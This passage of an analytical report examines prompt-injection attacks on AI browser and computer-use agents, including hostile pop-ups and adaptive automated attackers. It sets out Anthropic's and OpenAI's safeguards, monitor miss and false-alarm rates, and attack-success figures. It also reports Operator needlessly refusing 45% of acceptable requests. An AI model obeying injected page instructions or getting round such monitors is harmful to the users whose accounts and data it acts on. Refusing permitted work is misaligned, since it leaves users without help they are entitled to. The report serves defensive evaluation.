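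A pop-up's wording strongly affects how well defences work. Before the Utah group retrained it, the detector stopped every explicit VPI-Bench pop-up aimed at the browser agent but let through 87.0% of the attacks that used ordinary-looking pop-ups. Adapting an attack makes the most difference when a defence works against fixed pages, so a good result on a fixed set is weak evidence that the defence will stop a determined attacker.

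None of these studies combines a leading commercial model, ordinary-looking requests and a strong adaptive attacker. Saban included some plausible requests, such as an identity check before a form, and neither model followed them, but the requests were few and fixed. Huang and colleagues used an adaptive attacker on newer models, but a small open model wrote the attacker's revisions. The 92% from AdaptiveVPI comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. The pages that worked on that model also worked on two other open models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters, in more than 80% of runs, but none of these studies tested the pages on a model like those in commercial agents.

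## What Anthropic and OpenAI measured and built in

Anthropic and OpenAI also attack their own agents. They can test the model together with the finished product's protections, which outside researchers often cannot do. In late 2024 the companies had published little more than warnings and advice, but by 2026 Anthropic was reporting tests in which an automated attacker tried the same task 200 times.

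### Anthropic's advice for the 2024 beta

Developers using Anthropic's beta had to provide the computer that Claude would control, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained on the day of the release in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. Their safety therefore depended largely on how they set it up. The next day, Willison (2024) quoted Anthropic's advice to use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), limit access to sensitive data, allow only the internet domains that the task requires, and keep a person in the loop for sensitive work.

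Isolation limits the damage after an agent clicks a pop-up, though it does not make the click less likely. Malware in an otherwise empty virtual machine has no personal files to steal. A list of permitted sites stops a click from opening any other site, but it does not help if the hostile message arrives on a permitted one, such as the user's email. Anthropic's 2025 documentation still listed a virtual machine or container with minimal privileges first among its precautions.

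Anthropic had also trained the October 2024 model to resist prompt injection. But the passage Willison quoted defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, and the improvement it reports is in recognising hostile prompts "from a user". Text on a web page comes from someone else, which may be why the model did no better than the others when Zhang and colleagues tested it.

### Operator's protections

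OpenAI built more of the protection into the product. Its *Operator System Card*, which accompanied the January 2025 release, describes several safeguards, most of which the company tested separately.

One defense was training, which OpenAI tested on 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions in the prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model reached 23%. The instructions removed about a quarter of the failures, close to the reduction Zhang and colleagues got by telling agents to ignore pop-ups and on-screen instructions to click. Training seems to have halved the rest.

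OpenAI chose scenarios that earlier versions had failed, so the 62% does not estimate how often an unprotected agent would obey hostile pages in general. The set is also small, and 23% of it is about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

The monitor, a separate model that checks the screen as Operator works, caught that one. When it flags a possible injection, it pauses the agent until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a system, and it missed only one, a borderline case that did not work on Operator anyway. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300.

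At that false-alarm rate, a task of 30 screens would have almost a 10% chance of at least one needless pause if the alarms were independent. Real attacks are much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one.

The detection rate also applies only to attacks OpenAI already knew about. After one red-teaming session turned up new ones, the company raised the rate from 79% to 99% in a day, but until then the monitor had missed about a fifth of the attacks in the test.

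Operator also asks for confirmation before it finalises anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It refuses some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions, and refused 94% of a set of artificial test requests. On sensitive sites such as email, "Watch Mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

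Confirmations would do little to prevent the clicks in the pop-up experiment, because clicking a pop-up is not a purchase or a message. They could stop a later step, such as a payment on the page the pop-up opens, but only if the model requests confirmation. OpenAI reported the 92% figure as protection against the model's own mistakes, and a model that a hostile page has already misled may request confirmation less reliably.

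These safeguards match the pop-up paper's two recommendations, which were training before deployment and careful human oversight. The similarity does not show that OpenAI acted on the paper. The system card's reference list omits the paper but includes the OSWorld benchmark, which Tao Yu helped create. Anthropic had recommended human oversight before the paper came out.

### Later versions of Operator

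In March 2025 OpenAI let selected developers use the model behind Operator, including outside a browser. OpenAI warned that a successful injection could do more harm there because the agent might be working directly on the user's operating system. The company kept its injection checks, supplied software for running the agent in isolation, and recommended human oversight, much as Anthropic had done five months earlier.

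In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's original model with one based on o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Susceptibility on the injection test fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI kept the same monitor, which it called the "primary layer of defense". Two months later, Operator became part of ChatGPT agent.

### The cost of interruptions

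Each time the agent pauses or asks a question, the user loses some of the time it was meant to save. OpenAI had a reason to accept this delay, because when it ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests, the model made 13 mistakes, five of which were severe or hard to reverse. One was an email sent to the wrong person, and another was a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the rate at which the model asked when it should, so the estimate apparently assumes that users notice the mistake whenever the model asks. Some users may approve out of habit, especially if most requests are harmless. The system card doesn't report how often the model asked unnecessarily, and it includes no test of whether people read the requests. The 2008 NC State experiment with fake warnings suggests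 that many people dismiss dialog boxes without much thought, although an agent's question about a purchase might get more attention.

Caution also made the first Operator less useful. On a standard set of acceptable requests, it needlessly refused 45%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. The o3 version improved on this, wrongly refusing 13% of tasks in a separate test of agent tasks, down from 30%.

Anthropic's newer products require less of the user. "Auto mode" combines probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions, with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. This avoids the problem of users who approve everything, but protection then depends on how well the two detectors work against new attacks.

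### Anthropic's figures since 2026

Anthropic has published far more detail than OpenAI about repeated attacks. VentureBeat compared the two companies' disclosures in 2026 and noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figures on how success rates rise with repeated attempts.

The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The figures for the older Opus 4.6 come from the website SuperAlign, which attributes them to Anthropic's own tests. In the computer-use test, the agent operates a graphical interface directly while Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, attacks it and learns from failed attempts. The browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. All the system card figures are for models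 that reason before acting.

| Model | Surface | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% of attempts | not given |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% of scenarios | 57.1% of scenarios |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 5.11% of attempts, 8 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
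| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 0.08% of attempts, 1 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 | Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

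The Opus 4.6 results look very different depending on whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, while up to 200 attempts per scenario broke 78.6% of scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability that all 200 failed in a given scenario would be 0.822^200, or about 1 in 10^17, and the attacker would almost certainly have broken every scenario. The later system cards use 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so three scenarios probably resisted all 200 attempts while others were easy to break. With safeguards on, the attacker broke 57.1% of scenarios, which would be eight out of 14.

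That 78.6% is therefore comparable to Fable 5.1's two scenarios out of 14, or 14%, not to its 0.07% of attempts. The newer models resist attacks much better by either measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the Fable 5.1 figures describe the previous model.

### Why the figures do not form one trend

Anthropic changed its tests between releases, and some of the changes affected the results more than a new model did. The clearest case is in coding, where the attacker Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts on a set of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate on the same scenarios was 90.93%. Probes cut this to 18.21%, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario.

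Anthropic considers this a stress test, not an estimate of the real risk, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to test it. That is a fair reason to doubt the absolute rate, but the older attacker had the same advantage, so the increase shows how much a low rate can depend on the attacker's skill. The September card does not include an upgraded attacker for computer use or the browser.

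Some of the earlier figures were wrong because runs that Anthropic had labelled "without thinking" had let the newest models reason before acting. In the July card, Opus 5 without reasoning appeared to fail in 0.39% of computer-use attempts. The corrected figure is 3.57%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from one to four. An agent that skips reasoning to save time or money may be considerably easier to attack.

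The September tests also included a product feature that the July tests had left out. When a request to Fable 5.1 appears to involve hacking or dangerous biology, a classifier can pass it to an older model. In the browser test, about 16% of attempts switched models, and they accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Nearly all of those 21 succeeded against Opus 4.8. The switching, which was meant to guard against dangerous users, seems to have made the agent more vulnerable to hostile web pages.

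Gray Swan's public benchmark changed as well. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of tries, using attacks that had already worked on several models. In July, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 tries. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the tests included the switch to older models. On this newer version, the rate was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

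OpenAI's models did worse on this benchmark. In July, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries was 20.0%, barely better than its predecessor's 20.8%. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan built the benchmark with developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

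### Why browser results do not settle desktop use

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios or against Fable 5.1 in 110. Agents that control a whole desktop may not get the same level of protection. Opus 4.8 shows this most clearly, because its own resistance was weak and most of the protection had to come from the safeguards. Auto mode cut successful attempts against it from 31.5% to 0.08% in the browser, but safeguards in the computer-use test cut them only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The number of computer-use scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose by one, probably by chance.

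Part of the reason is that the computer-use test used only the probes, without the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Agents that work through a graphical interface also seem harder to protect. On Gray Swan's September benchmark, attackers beat Fable 5.1 within 15 tries in 4.1% of computer-use cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and none when the agent used other software tools. On a desktop, an agent may also be able to reach local files and programs that a browser would block.

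The browser result is also limited, because Anthropic tested the later models with attacks that red-teamers had developed against an earlier one, Opus 4.7. The attackers had no chance to study auto mode and look for a way around it. Anthropic's safeguards may be much stronger than the detector that failed against the Utah group's adaptive attacker, but a test with reused attacks cannot show that.

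### Whether the problem can be solved

After the Opus 5 release, The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in the browser. It contrasted the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied the earlier Opus 4.5, had called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

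The two views are compatible. OpenAI was talking about a complete solution, and no number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail too. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of hostile pages, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The case for Opus 5 is practical. Attacks that succeeded against an unprotected Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios succeeded in none against Opus 5 with auto mode, so anyone who reuses known attacks on that product is likely to fail. But Opus 5 without auto mode still failed in 11 scenarios, so the model alone doesn't account for the zero. The coding results also give reason to doubt that the zero would hold against a much better attacker.

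All these rates come from staged attacks, so they don't measure how often agents meet hostile pages in ordinary use or how much users have lost. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality, since a real attacker does not know the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. But it also points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If Fable 5.1's computer-use rate of 0.07% applied to such an email, the attack would succeed against about seven of every 10,000 agents that read it. The harm would depend on what those seven agents could reach, so following Anthropic's 2024 advice to isolate the machine and limit its access to sensitive data would still reduce the harm.
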